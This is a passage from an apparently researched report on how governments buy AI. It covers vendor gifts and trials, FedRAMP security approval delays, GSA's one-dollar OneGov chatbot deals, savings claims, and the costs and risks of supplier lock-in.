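### Gifts and trials for the police

Police departments are a likely place for a free offer to succeed, because in some cities they can buy technology without asking the IT department. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied used AI for tasks such as reading licence plates and detecting gunshots. They also cite New Orleans, where Palantir donated software that uses past records to forecast crime, known as predictive policing software, as a "philanthropic gift". The city paid nothing, so a threshold based on price could not trigger a review.

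A city can close this gap by giving donated systems much the same scrutiny as those it buys. One large city in the study sends anything involving an outside company, including gifts, through a central review and requires a contract that describes the work.

A trial leads to a purchase in a slightly different way. Suppose a company lends Larkford's police a set of gunshot sensors for six months. Officers get used to the alerts, and the police chief wants to keep the sensors at $400,000 a year, which is far above the city's threshold. The department needs a reason not to hold a tender, so the company offers a sole-source letter declaring that it is the only maker and seller of the product.

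The letter is probably accurate, but it doesn't show whether another company's sensors would detect gunshots just as well. By then, the trial may also have shaped the requirements. If the police ask for alerts within 60 seconds, shown on the kind of map officers have learned to read, they may be describing the sensors already installed.

Trials can still be useful if the police measure performance, such as how many alerts turn out to be real gunshots and how many gunshots the sensors miss. They may have to devise the measures themselves, as staff did in one city that bought a gunshot detection system and got no performance results or advice on assessing it from the vendor. By contrast, a company selling autonomous drones told another city about its technology's limitations, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of places where they would be inaccurate.

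### Would governments have chosen something else?

Without the vendor's offer, a government might have bought the same system, a rival's, or nothing. In a case like New Orleans, buying nothing seems at least as likely as buying a rival's system, since a city that accepts a free forecasting tool may never have planned to pay for one. A tender wouldn't show whether a government would have bought nothing, because it compares products after the government has decided to buy one.

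Companies offer trials where they expect to sell, so even good data on trials would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company offers free trials to 40 cities and 20 of them buy its product, while only 12 of 60 similar cities without a trial do. The purchase rate is 50% with a trial and 20% without one, but if 45% of the chosen cities would have bought the product anyway, the trial added only five percentage points. To isolate the trial's effect, a researcher would need to compare cities that were equally interested beforehand, and none of the evidence above does this.

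The evidence is much better for repeat purchases. The defence ministry said it chose Palantir in 2025 because it already had Palantir, and the energy operator gave nearly the same reason. In both cases the earlier purchase largely determined the later one. Buyers do have a motive to exaggerate the difficulty of changing supplier, because that difficulty makes the direct award lawful. Still, it is hard to imagine the ministry rebuilding its systems for a modest saving.

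The question then is whether the first purchase was vendor-led, and much less is known about that purchase. The ministry chose Palantir in or before 2022, but the notices from 2022 and 2025 don't establish whether the company approached the ministry first or which other products officials considered.

Palantir's record elsewhere gives some reason to think it would often have won a competition anyway. About half of its federal money since 2024 came through competitive contracts. In fiscal 2025 it also led the companies selling through the Defense Department's commercial solutions openings, with 40% of the unclassified spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). But that share was only $27 million, and a single award supplied $19.6 million of it. A company that already works across the Army also has an advantage in later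 competitions there, so Palantir's wins partly depend on the contracts it got without competing.

Agencies also keep suppliers out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Palantir was fighting for the chance to bid on a new data analysis system at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign militaries. The company complained that the agency had refused to consider a commercial product. A formal protest is also a way for a vendor to influence a purchase, but Palantir wouldn't have needed one if its access to the Pentagon were enough to decide what agencies buy.

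The evidence supports the claim that vendors start some purchases in cities and federal agencies, but it does not support an estimate of how many. It also shows that the first supplier can be very hard to replace. It does not prove that vendors' offers change who that first supplier is. These offers probably matter most for gifts and built-in features, where officials do not compare alternatives, and less for large systems that several people have to approve.

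Governments could find this out fairly easily. Larkford could add two questions to its purchase form, asking who first suggested the product and which others the staff looked at, and ask them about free tools as well. After a few years, it would know how often the vendor made the first suggestion and staff looked at no other products.

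## Do long sales cycles favour established suppliers?

The first supplier of an AI system can be very hard to replace, so it matters whether slow buying affects who becomes the first supplier. How much a long sales cycle favours large firms over start-ups depends on which stages are slow and whether every supplier has to go through them.

### How long each stage takes

American federal agencies start planning a budget about eighteen months before the money arrives, so there may be no funding set aside for a vendor's new idea. They also cannot commit most one-year funds after 30 September, so they look for ways to commit what is left before then. Crowder (2026) argues in *How GovCon Firms Can Win Federal Fiscal Year-End Contracts* that contractors who began preparing months earlier have an advantage in this period. Crowder offers advice rather than data and works for a company that serves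 those contractors, but the claim is plausible because an agency with eight weeks left can hardly run a large new tender.

Next, officials write the requirement and get it approved. This may be the longest stage and is the worst measured. Approvals alone can account for half of the two years that Veterans Affairs leaders described to GAO. The Defense Department has a tracker for purchases above $250 million that should record four milestones before the request goes out, but GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) found gaps in it. The main federal database holds only the dates of the request and the signature.

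Procurement administrative lead time is the time between a solicitation and the contract award. For defence contracts and orders above $250,000, GAO found that the median fell from 41 days in fiscal 2019 to 32 in fiscal 2022. The median for information technology was 25 days over the whole period, while for purchases of $50 million or more it rose from 185 days to 255. These figures exclude any time before the solicitation, so a 25-day purchase may have followed a year of meetings.

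Older figures are much higher. In 1995, GAO's *Information Technology* reported that purchases took an average of 158 days for contracts under $250,000 and 669 days for those of $25 million or more. But a few very slow purchases can raise an average, so comparing these figures with the recent medians would exaggerate the improvement.

Competition seems to add less time than its critics suggest. In fiscal 2022, the median competed award took 31 days and the median uncompeted award 35, although the competed group includes many quick orders from suppliers already on a framework. Among new stand-alone contracts of $50 million or more, competed ones took 262 days and uncompeted ones 207, but a year earlier the uncompeted ones were slower.

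A losing bidder can protest after the award. GAO then has up to 100 days to decide. During that time the agency usually has to pause the new contract, and the old supplier often continues under an extension. Lead-time figures exclude this delay too, because the contract is already signed. British authorities normally wait at least eight working days before signing so that losing bidders can object first.

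The US overhaul of federal purchasing rules is partly aimed at the early stages of buying. According to GovCIO Media's *OMB Seeks Public Comment on Landmark Federal Acquisition Overhaul*, it would replace a five-page rule on written purchasing plans with a one-page tip sheet and sometimes let agencies plan orally. That could save a lot of time, but there is so little data on these stages that it will be hard to tell whether it does.

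### Why waiting hurts some suppliers more than others

The delay tends to be shorter for a supplier that already holds a long-term contract, because it can receive an order under that contract, while a newcomer usually needs a new one. GAO's medians for the Defense Department, in days from request to signature, show this gap at every award size.

| Value | New stand-alone contract | Order under an existing contract |
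|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to $10 million | 90 | 18 |
| $10 million to $50 million | 132 | 76 |
| $50 million to $250 million | 213 | 134 |
| $250 million or more | 322 | 129 |

Some of the gap between orders and new contracts reflects what the department was buying. Its logistics agency places routine supply orders by computer in less than a day, which lowers the medians for small orders. The gap is smaller in the Army, where orders took 49 days and new contracts 70, and larger in the Navy, at 50 and 132. Winning a long-term contract took a median of 179 days. Orders made up 78% of the awards GAO counted, so most defence purchases were closed to firms without such a contract.

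A long sale can also use up a start-up's cash. For example, a start-up with $4 million in the bank that spends $200,000 a month can last 20 months, which isn't enough for a two-year sale. If it also has to spend $1.5 million on security approval, it can last about 12. For a company with 50 other customers, the same wait is a minor expense, and the company can sell to the next agency without paying for the approval again.

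A newcomer can avoid some of the delay by selling through a reseller that already has contracts, though it gives up part of the price and depends on another company's sales staff. OpenAI, for example, offers its products to agencies directly or through the reseller Carahsoft (OpenAI, 2026). Large cloud companies have played a similar role for AI models. In 2025, FedScoop reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no security approval of their own and still depended somewhat on providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI was therefore reaching some government users through Microsoft, which sells them its own AI assistant.

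Delay can also make the product obsolete. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but agencies could not use it for their most sensitive unclassified work until it received the highest level of federal cloud approval in August 2024. By then, OpenAI had been selling its successor, GPT-4o, for three months. *Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever* (2026) calculates that GPT-4 waited 17 months for this approval and GPT-4o only three, and treats the difference as a sign of faster approval. But both models were approved in August 2024, so GPT-4o's wait may be shorter mainly because it came out in May 2024, shortly before that date.

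Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and retired it about a year later. The model reached Amazon's government cloud within five months of its release. Awarding the median new defence contract, which takes 97 days, would have used up about a quarter of the model's life. Awarding a contract of $50 million or more would have used up 70% of it, and a two-year purchase would have taken about twice as long as the model was available.

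A tender that names a model, or copies its features into the requirements, may describe a product that is no longer on sale when the agency signs. Existing suppliers cope better because they can often move a customer to the new model under their current contract. A bidder cannot change the offer it wrote months earlier unless the tender allows updates. Agencies can avoid much of this by specifying results, as the Open Contracting Partnership recommends, but they then need to test each new model themselves.

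### The security approval queue

The clearest example of delay affecting which suppliers can sell to government is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs. It checks the security of cloud services, which include most AI products, before federal agencies use them. Each agency used to do its own check. Now one approval is meant to serve them all, and Jessica Salmoiraghi of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told FedScoop that it "really becomes a license to participate".

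GAO's *Cloud Security*, published in January 2024, describes the usual route to FedRAMP authorisation. A supplier first has to find an agency willing to sponsor it. The supplier writes a security plan and hires an accredited assessor to test the service and report its weaknesses. The agency reviews the results and, if satisfied, authorises the service for its own use. FedRAMP staff then do a final review, after which other agencies can rely on the same evidence.

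Eight suppliers gave GAO estimates of what this had cost them, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totalling $12.4 million, an average of about $1.5 million. The suppliers counted different things. One included only its assessor's fee of $367,000, while a small business that reported $3 million also included staff and changes to its systems. The true average is probably higher, since half of the eight left out labour.

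Finding a sponsor may be a bigger obstacle for suppliers than the cost. Four suppliers, two of them small businesses, told GAO that agencies wanted their services but didn't want to sponsor them. Agencies had a reason to hold back, since the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that each sponsorship cost it $380,000, and any other agency could then use the result. A company that already works for an agency has a contact there whom it can ask for sponsorship. GAO spoke to only 13 suppliers, all of which had at least started the process, so its report can't show how many firms never tried.

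By mid-2024, FedRAMP had approved fewer than 350 services in ten years and had a backlog of more than 75 (FedRAMP, 2025). Companies that sell help with approval put the usual time at 18 to 24 months. One of them, Kovr.ai, claimed to have got through in 42 days, according to BriefGlance's *AI Partnership Slashes FedRAMP Authorization from Two Years to 42 Days* (2026). It did so with Knox Systems, a managed cloud provider, so the faster approval involved depending on another supplier.

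### What the faster route did for AI companies

In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a new route that lets suppliers apply without a sponsor and show their security through measurable indicators that software can check, instead of long written descriptions. FedRAMP (2025) reported that by September 2025 it had also cleared the old route's backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days, though the time taken by earlier steps still depended on the supplier, assessor and sponsor. It approved 144 services in that fiscal year, up from fewer than 50 the year before.

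In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising some AI chatbots for authorisation. Its conditions included a listing on GSA's pre-negotiated schedule, readiness within two months, and either demand from at least five of the largest agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers (FedRAMP, 2025). A start-up that no agency has tried can't easily show that demand. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the priority list.

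Even OpenAI took longer than planned to gain approval. It joined the list on 2 September 2025 and aimed for the lowest level of approval by early November. It announced approval at the moderate level on 27 April 2026, nearly eight months after joining. According to FedRAMP's timeline, the longest funding lapse in the government's history had delayed the second stage of the pilot. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News 2026* (2026) reports that this stage was open only to prioritised AI products, firms that had passed the first stage, and a few critical services, such as compliance tools.

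The route opened to everyone in June 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The new rules replaced the old levels with classes, from A for beginners to D for the most sensitive data. Class A lets a supplier start small and spend more as agencies show interest (FedRAMP, 2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) counted seven approvals in Class A, 12 pilot approvals in Class B and 14 in Class C by early November. Perplexity, an AI search company, had the first full Class C approval, roughly equivalent to the old moderate level. Nearly 100 more products were in the process, including some from Anthropic.

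Approval now costs less to get, but keeping it can be expensive. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Some firms had objected that they lacked the staff to fix such flaws within days. Waterman's demand is reasonable, since attackers can exploit a flaw before a small company hires the staff to fix it, but it will probably shut some small companies out.

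### Does delay protect the buyer?

Defenders of long reviews can argue that these reviews find things a quick look would miss. The best test of this is GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reconstructs its history from internal documents and interviews.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and began using it. FedRAMP's reviewers received the product that April and asked for diagrams of how data is encrypted as it moves between servers. Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but Microsoft never produced what the reviewers wanted. Its representative said there was no standard for the diagrams, and the company maintains that the product meets federal requirements. FedRAMP ended the talks in October 2023, after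 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of work. In 2024 a second team reviewed only two of the product's many services, found fundamental problems, and said it lacked confidence in the system's overall security.

FedRAMP approved GCC High with conditions on 26 December 2024. The FedRAMP team wrote in its summary that refusal would affect several agencies already using the product.

The review exposed weaknesses but didn't protect the buyers, because they had the product throughout. A long review protects buyers only if the reviewer can still reject the product at the end. During those four and a half years, GCC High spread to other agencies and to defence contractors, and its "in process" listing on the government's marketplace advertised it for free. Microsoft complained that the delay held back sales, but a start-up with the same unanswered questions and no sponsor would have had none.

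This is a reason to be careful with trials. Smith (2026) reports in *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies* that GSA now pilots new tools before passing the results to standards bodies, reversing the old order. If a tool spreads before the standards bodies finish their work, they will be in the same position as the GCC High reviewers.

### New suppliers or bigger old ones?

GSA's claim that 20x removes barriers that kept innovative companies out of government is partly true. The first four firms approved through it, in July 2025, included Vanta, which sells compliance software, and Flock Safety, known for its licence-plate readers. The route has also made AI developers less dependent on the large cloud providers, since OpenAI can now sell to agencies under its own approval. But OpenAI was already well established, and the approved list also includes Google.

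FedRAMP approval doesn't guarantee sales. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this. In July 2026 it also stopped publishing how many agencies reuse each approval, according to its change log. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the newly approved suppliers are winning work.

Other shortcuts have mostly helped companies that were already large. GSA's OneGov programme began in spring 2025 but signed its first direct contract with a small business only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The Pentagon's August 2026 memo on funding Palantir also urged agencies to find ways to work with the company (Wakeman, 2026, *Palantir’s no-bid pipeline just got bigger*). The difference seems to be that suppliers can apply to 20x on their own initiative, whereas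 OneGov and the memo depend on officials choosing a company, and officials tend to choose companies they know.

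## Did the one-dollar AI deals tie agencies to their suppliers?

OneGov's AI offers cost agencies almost nothing at first, but critics expect agencies to pay more later. The first offer came on 6 August 2025, when GSA announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for $1 for a year. The price was per agency, so a department with 100,000 staff would pay the same as a commission with 50. OpenAI also provided training materials and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models.

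Six days later, GSA (2025) announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude and opened the offer to Congress and the courts. Google followed with Gemini at 47 cents, and Elon Musk's xAI with Grok at 42 cents for 18 months. According to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services* (2025), Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months to millions of government users who already had its G5 licence. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* observed that prices seemed to fall with each deal as companies undercut one another. The difference between 47 cents and a dollar can't have mattered to any agency, so the companies were probably competing for users and publicity.

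Agencies took up the offers quickly. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, said agencies had placed more than 120 orders. These orders gave about 3.4 million people access to the tools, and by September GSA put the number at roughly 3.5 million. Both figures include people who may never have used the tools.

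### What replaced the dollar

The main offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. A month earlier, agencies could find little information about what would follow. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) describes the web pages of Carahsoft, the reseller for several of the deals. Gemini customers would have to renew at a price per user. ChatGPT subscriptions would not renew automatically, and their price would depend on the number of users. The Claude page gave only the end date.

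OpenAI eventually chose a different pricing model, in which agencies would pay for the tokens they use, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies get half off the usage price, with no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company is dropping its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month. The terms run from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. They also cover state, local and tribal governments, so Larkford could order under them too.

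Anthropic extended its old offer by a month and then adopted the same model. Wilkinson (2026) reported a 40% discount on usage, also with no minimum purchase, in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. In November, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that Google had extended its 47-cent offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027.

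| Product | First offer | Terms by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | No licence fee, 50% off usage until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency for a year, plus a one-month extension | 40% off usage, no minimum |
| Gemini | 47 cents per agency for a year | Same offer until 28 February 2027 |
| Grok | 42 cents per agency for 18 months | First offer still running |

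Paying by usage makes the bill hard to predict. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Forrester, which warns that a few heavy users can account for a large share of the cost. Suppose an agency has 10,000 users, of whom 9,500 each use $4 of tokens a month at the normal price. The other 500 each use $200 on long research and coding tasks. The normal bill would be $138,000 a month, and OpenAI's discount would cut it to $69,000, or $828,000 a year, compared with $1 the year before. The heaviest 5% of users would account for nearly three-quarters of the bill.

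This is a large increase, but it doesn't prove lock-in. When a price rises from a dollar to roughly what other customers pay, a subsidy has ended. Lock-in would mean that the agency kept paying even though a rival was cheaper or better.

### Buying-in and behavioural dependence

Critics suspect the AI companies of buying-in, which means selling below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later. The Federal Acquisition Regulation describes two ways to recover it, by increasing the contract amount after the award or by winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. The regulation doesn't ban the practice, but it lists reduced competition and poor performance as possible results. It directs contracting officers to seek a price commitment for as much of the programme as is practical, for example by fixing the prices of later years as options in the first contract. Officers must also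 stop the supplier from recovering its losses through contract changes or follow-on contracts.

These safeguards did little for the AI deals. The one-dollar offers didn't include prices for a second year. Officials' duty to police follow-on contracts applies when they analyse the supplier's costs, but agencies buy chatbots as commercial products and usually compare the price with what other customers pay. Buying-in is also hard to tell from ordinary marketing, because the difference lies in how the supplier expects to get its money back. A dollar for a whole department is surely below cost, since every answer uses computing power, but a company might accept that loss to find out which agencies like its product.

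Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law professor, applied the warning to OneGov in a March 2026 paper. FedScoop quotes her describing the dollar as "a nominal cost that makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk", with the real costs arriving later. She argues that employees set up projects in a chatbot, build their routines around it and stop working in other ways, though she doesn't claim that the deals create traditional technical lock-in to one product. Managers who want to change supplier at the end of the year then have to undo months of habits as well as buy new licences. The supplier knows this, so the agency's bargaining position is weaker than on the day it signed.

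Tillipman gave herself as an example at a webinar in August, saying she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. Cancelling a tool may not end its use. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved.

Given this timing, she proposes that agencies get binding prices for the period after the promotion before they start. They would also limit the size of pilots and track how dependent they are becoming, and GSA would have to publish the later costs of every offer. These are sensible precautions whether or not she is right about the size of the problem. Her evidence is the regulation, the economics of switching and resellers' published prices, which show how dependence could develop but don't measure whether it has.

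Mike Horton, the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, told FedScoop that the vendors wanted him to build workflows on their products so that he couldn't get out when the price rose. He also objected that agencies, not vendors, were paying to connect the tools to their systems. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency would have had to pay for integration at the full licence price too. That is true, but money spent connecting a product adds to the cost of leaving it, which was Horton's main worry.

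### The protests that GAO didn't decide

Ask Sage, whose chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained about the missing prices for later years, sought a ruling on lock-in by protesting to GAO against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers in August 2025. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported that the company then challenged Google's offer. Ask Sage argued that an unlimited licence for a dollar was inconsistent with commercial practice, risked lock-in and would frustrate later competition. It also said the products lacked the necessary security approval, an objection that became much weaker when OpenAI gained FedRAMP approval in 2026. Chaillan told Washington Technology that the dollar covered only the user interface and that agencies would still owe regular fees for the secure models.

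GSA replied that it had not awarded a new contract. ChatGPT had been on Carahsoft's existing schedule contract since June 2024, and the one-dollar offer only changed the price list. GAO agreed that this was a contract modification, which it doesn't normally review. It makes an exception when a modification goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only a company that could have bid for that contract can protest on those grounds. Ask Sage also sold its products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier to the contractor and dismissed the case. GAO dismissed the Anthropic protest the same day.

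Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) quotes Chaillan blaming "exploitative loopholes". Under the rulings' reasoning, companies that sell through a large reseller generally can't challenge the change at GAO when that reseller lists a competitor at a dollar, though they are among the most likely to lose business. As a result, no one has ruled on whether the offers amounted to buying-in.

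### GSA's reply and its savings figure

GSA presents the short, cheap offers as trials. Lawrence Hale, a senior official in its technology buying office, told FedScoop that the agency had deliberately limited their length to lower the barrier to entry, and would look at demand, performance and market conditions before deciding what to do next. Smeltzer accepted that prices "will eventually increase" but said the offers had already created significant value.

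GSA measures this value in dollars saved. In April 2026 it credited OneGov with saving $1.1 billion in its first year. By September the total was $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from the AI agreements. GSA's announcements don't explain how it calculated these totals. Most importantly, they omit the baseline, which is what agencies would have spent without the deals.

The baseline for savings is fairly clear for software that agencies already paid for. If an agency paid $100 per user last year and pays $30 for the same product now, it has saved $70 per user. But few agencies were paying for chatbots for all their staff before August 2025, so measuring savings against the list price assumes that they would have bought the licences anyway.

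The size of the savings figure suggests that GSA valued the licences at close to their commercial price and counted people who rarely use them. Savings of $1.4 billion for 3.5 million employees with access come to $400 each, more than two years of OpenAI's standard licence fee, which is now $180 a year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI normally charges for usage on top of the fee and some employees have access to several products, but $400 each would be hard to reach without those two assumptions.

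Murphy's test is more useful. She told FedScoop that a deal is good only "if you get something you need for less than you were willing to pay". Suppose agencies would have paid $400 each for a quarter of the 3.5 million employees, and that access for the rest was worth $50 each to them. The deals would then have saved $350 million on the first group. Access for the second group would be worth about $131 million, but it would have saved no money because agencies would not otherwise have bought it. The total benefit would be $481 million, roughly a third of GSA's figure. These assumptions are invented, but the total will be well below $1.4 billion under any plausible assumptions in which agencies would have paid far less than $400 each for many employees.

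GSA believes its savings total may be too low. Smeltzer pointed out in Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026) that some agencies had used OneGov prices to bargain for discounts on their own contracts, and that GSA's total doesn't include those savings. This effect is probably real, but nobody has published its size.

Forecasts of savings deserve more caution. When GSA (2025) announced its Microsoft agreement in September 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that it would save taxpayers more than $3 billion in the first year. A year later, GSA's total savings figure for all of OneGov was little more than half that. Either far fewer agencies used the Microsoft offer than Nadella expected, or the two figures measure different things.

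### A giveaway that led to sales

Microsoft had made the government a free offer before, and agencies went on to pay. After Russian hackers broke into several agencies in the SolarWinds attack, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. In 2021 Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. In November 2024 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published an investigation of what followed, drawing on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees.

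Many federal employees had a Microsoft licence called G3. The G5 licence had more advanced security tools and a retail price nearly 60% higher. Agencies had resisted it for years, partly because they already had other vendors' tools that did some of the same things. Microsoft gave them the G5 security features free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them and train staff. The company had learned from an earlier free trial of a single security tool, which fewer agencies took up than it wanted.

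Its salespeople also advised agencies to save money by cancelling rival products that the upgrade made redundant. This probably did more than habit to keep agencies on G5. An agency that had cancelled its other security products would have to buy that protection again before returning to G3 at the end of the trial. Executives at two rivals, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica that their companies lost federal business afterwards.

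According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for G5 in 2022 and 2023. Most of these salespeople spoke anonymously, and Karan Sondhi, who gave his name, now works for Trellix. Microsoft said that agencies were free to use other vendors and kept the upgrades because the upgrades worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products. A renewal rate of 100% could mean that customers were locked in or that they were satisfied. Agencies had refused the same upgrade for years, and the hacking may have changed their minds as much as the free year did.

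In April 2026, ProPublica compared Microsoft's earlier G5 giveaway with the cheap AI deals and advised agencies to be wary of freebies. The comparison fits Copilot best. Microsoft offered it free only to people who already had G5, so the earlier giveaway helped create the customers for the later one. The comparison fits ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini less well. With G5, Microsoft was extending software that agencies already ran and replacing competitors' tools. The three chatbots arrived at about the same time, and an employee can use all of them in a web browser without uninstalling anything.

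### How much extra could a supplier charge?

A buyer that cares only about money changes supplier if the yearly saving, multiplied by the number of years it will benefit, is greater than the switching cost. Lock-in therefore lets the current supplier charge more than its rival each year, by up to the switching cost divided by that number of years.

In a hypothetical agency, 10,000 people use one chatbot. Training them to use another would cost $2.4 million if each needed four hours at $60 an hour. Rebuilding saved instructions and connections to other systems would cost $800,000. A new contract, a security review and a few weeks of running both tools would cost $400,000, bringing the total cost of switching to $3.6 million.

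If the agency looks three years ahead, a rival has to save it more than $1.2 million a year, or $120 per user, to be worth switching to. A rival that charges $180 per user per year will lose to a current supplier that charges just under $300 for an equally good product. Other assumptions considerably change how much more the current supplier can charge.

| Situation | Switching cost | Years considered | Maximum premium per user per year |
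|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know one tool | $3.6 million | 1 | $360 |
| Staff know one tool | $3.6 million | 3 | $120 |
| Staff know one tool | $3.6 million | 9 | $40 |
| Most staff already use the rival's tool too | $600,000 | 3 | $20 |

Officials who look only a year ahead, perhaps because their budget covers only a year, are the easiest to overcharge. Looking three years ahead at every renewal is also expensive, because the agency could accept the $120 premium three times and pay $10.8 million over nine years to avoid a one-time cost of $3.6 million.

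A supplier rarely knows a customer's switching cost, and one that guesses too high loses the customer. An agency can also leave gradually, starting with the teams that find it easiest. The formula assumes that the two products are equally good, which seldom stays true for long in AI. At the same hourly rate, a new model that saves each employee ten hours a year would be worth $600 per user, enough to justify switching in every row.

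### What several suppliers change

Some agencies keep more than one supplier, as in the table's last row. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles human resources for the federal government, gives its staff ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that more than 70% of staff use at least one of these tools. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wants people to be able to move to the best tool as models improve, so that "vendors can compete for our business every day".

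This is the best available evidence against the strong version of the lock-in claim, because several companies offered their products for almost nothing at the same time. If OpenAI raised its price sharply, OPM could send more work to Claude without a new tender, a new security review or much retraining. OPM's staff have also used AI to build internal dashboards and rewrite software for the centres that answer retirees' questions, and this code can usually keep running after a change of supplier. Saved projects and carefully adjusted instructions are harder to move.

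The renewal terms also make it easier to switch suppliers, because they include no licence fee and no minimum order. Under licences at $180 each, a second chatbot for 10,000 people would cost $1.8 million a year even if hardly anyone opened it. Under the renewal terms, it costs almost nothing until someone uses it. An agency that is unhappy with ChatGPT can stop spending on it the next day without breaking a contract. These terms are far from the trap Horton described, in which the price jumps once the agency can't leave.

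But the terms protect agencies less than they seem to. A 50% discount applies to a price that OpenAI sets, and the announced terms don't cap that price. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected vendors to show agencies how much they were using and what it cost to serve them. A percentage off the commercial rate doesn't reveal that cost. OpenAI's government sales chief, Felipe Millon, had said that large agencies were likely to get better prices than a commercial customer because of their size, so they may have been able to negotiate part of the discount anyway.

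An agency may also offer four tools without each employee using all four. Tillipman's point about habit concerns individuals, and an office in which half the staff rely on ChatGPT and half on Claude may be as reluctant to give up either as an office that has only one. The agency can still make the suppliers compete for new work, but it has two groups to persuade when it wants to cancel a tool. It may also find it hard to stop buying chatbots altogether. Competition limits what any one company can charge, but it doesn't make stopping easier.

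Longer commitments have followed some OneGov discounts. The Transportation Department chose Google Workspace, a set of office programs, under a five-year, $89 million contract. Executives at Google and Carahsoft told FedScoop that OneGov savings made the contract possible. As well as AI, it covers email and documents, which are harder to replace than a chatbot. But the department moved its first users in about 22 days and had about 50,000 more to move, so even a large agency can change its office software.

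The Department of Health and Human Services is harder to interpret. It was the first agency to take ChatGPT for a dollar, and it has also given Anthropic a sole-source contract, according to FedScoop. The dollar deal evidently didn't stop it from buying from a second supplier, but it chose that supplier without a competition.

The renewals so far count against the prediction that suppliers would raise prices steeply as soon as the offers ended, but they don't rule out a slower rise. Agencies didn't start paying for usage until October 2026, and a supplier that hoped to profit from their dependence would have good reason to wait until more offices had built their work around its product. The end of OpenAI's agreement in December 2028 will be a better test, because by then some agencies will have used ChatGPT for more than three years, and the agreement could have brought in many cities and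 states with less bargaining power than the federal government.

Outsiders can't yet tell which agencies are becoming dependent. GSA publishes the number of people with access, and OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, a figure that combines federal, state and local staff. Neither has published how often people use each product, which agencies renewed or left, how many systems agencies have connected, or what agencies have paid since October.

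GSA could learn a lot by collecting those figures over the next few months. Since 1 October, agencies have had to pay for each use of ChatGPT, while Gemini remains available for 47 cents until the end of February. Agencies that have both can save money by moving routine work, such as summarising documents, to Gemini. If many do so, habit isn't tying them closely to ChatGPT. If they keep paying for ChatGPT on tasks that both tools do equally well, that will be the first direct evidence for Tillipman's argument.

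## What does it cost to leave a supplier, and do exit terms help?

A chatbot that runs in a web browser is probably one of the easiest AI products to stop using. Governments have used office software, cloud services and large databases for much longer. Auditors and regulators have found that leaving suppliers of these products is often slow, but the most quoted figure for the cost is poorly supported.

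### The $112 million for Microsoft Office

NetChoice (2023), a trade association whose members include Google, published a study of lock-in in American government software. According to its summary, the government spent $112 million more on Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, to avoid "perceived costs to switch". FedScoop repeated the figure and attributed it to a 2021 purchase by the Department of Agriculture.

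In August of that year, the department asked resellers for prices on email, office programs and related tools for about 122,500 users, and said it would accept only Microsoft products. Westwind Computer Products, a small reseller offering Google Workspace, protested to GAO. Westwind had already forced the department to cancel an earlier version of the purchase that spring. Nyczepir (2021), in *IT reseller challenges USDA's '20-year tradition' of sticking with Microsoft*, reported that the second protest also succeeded.

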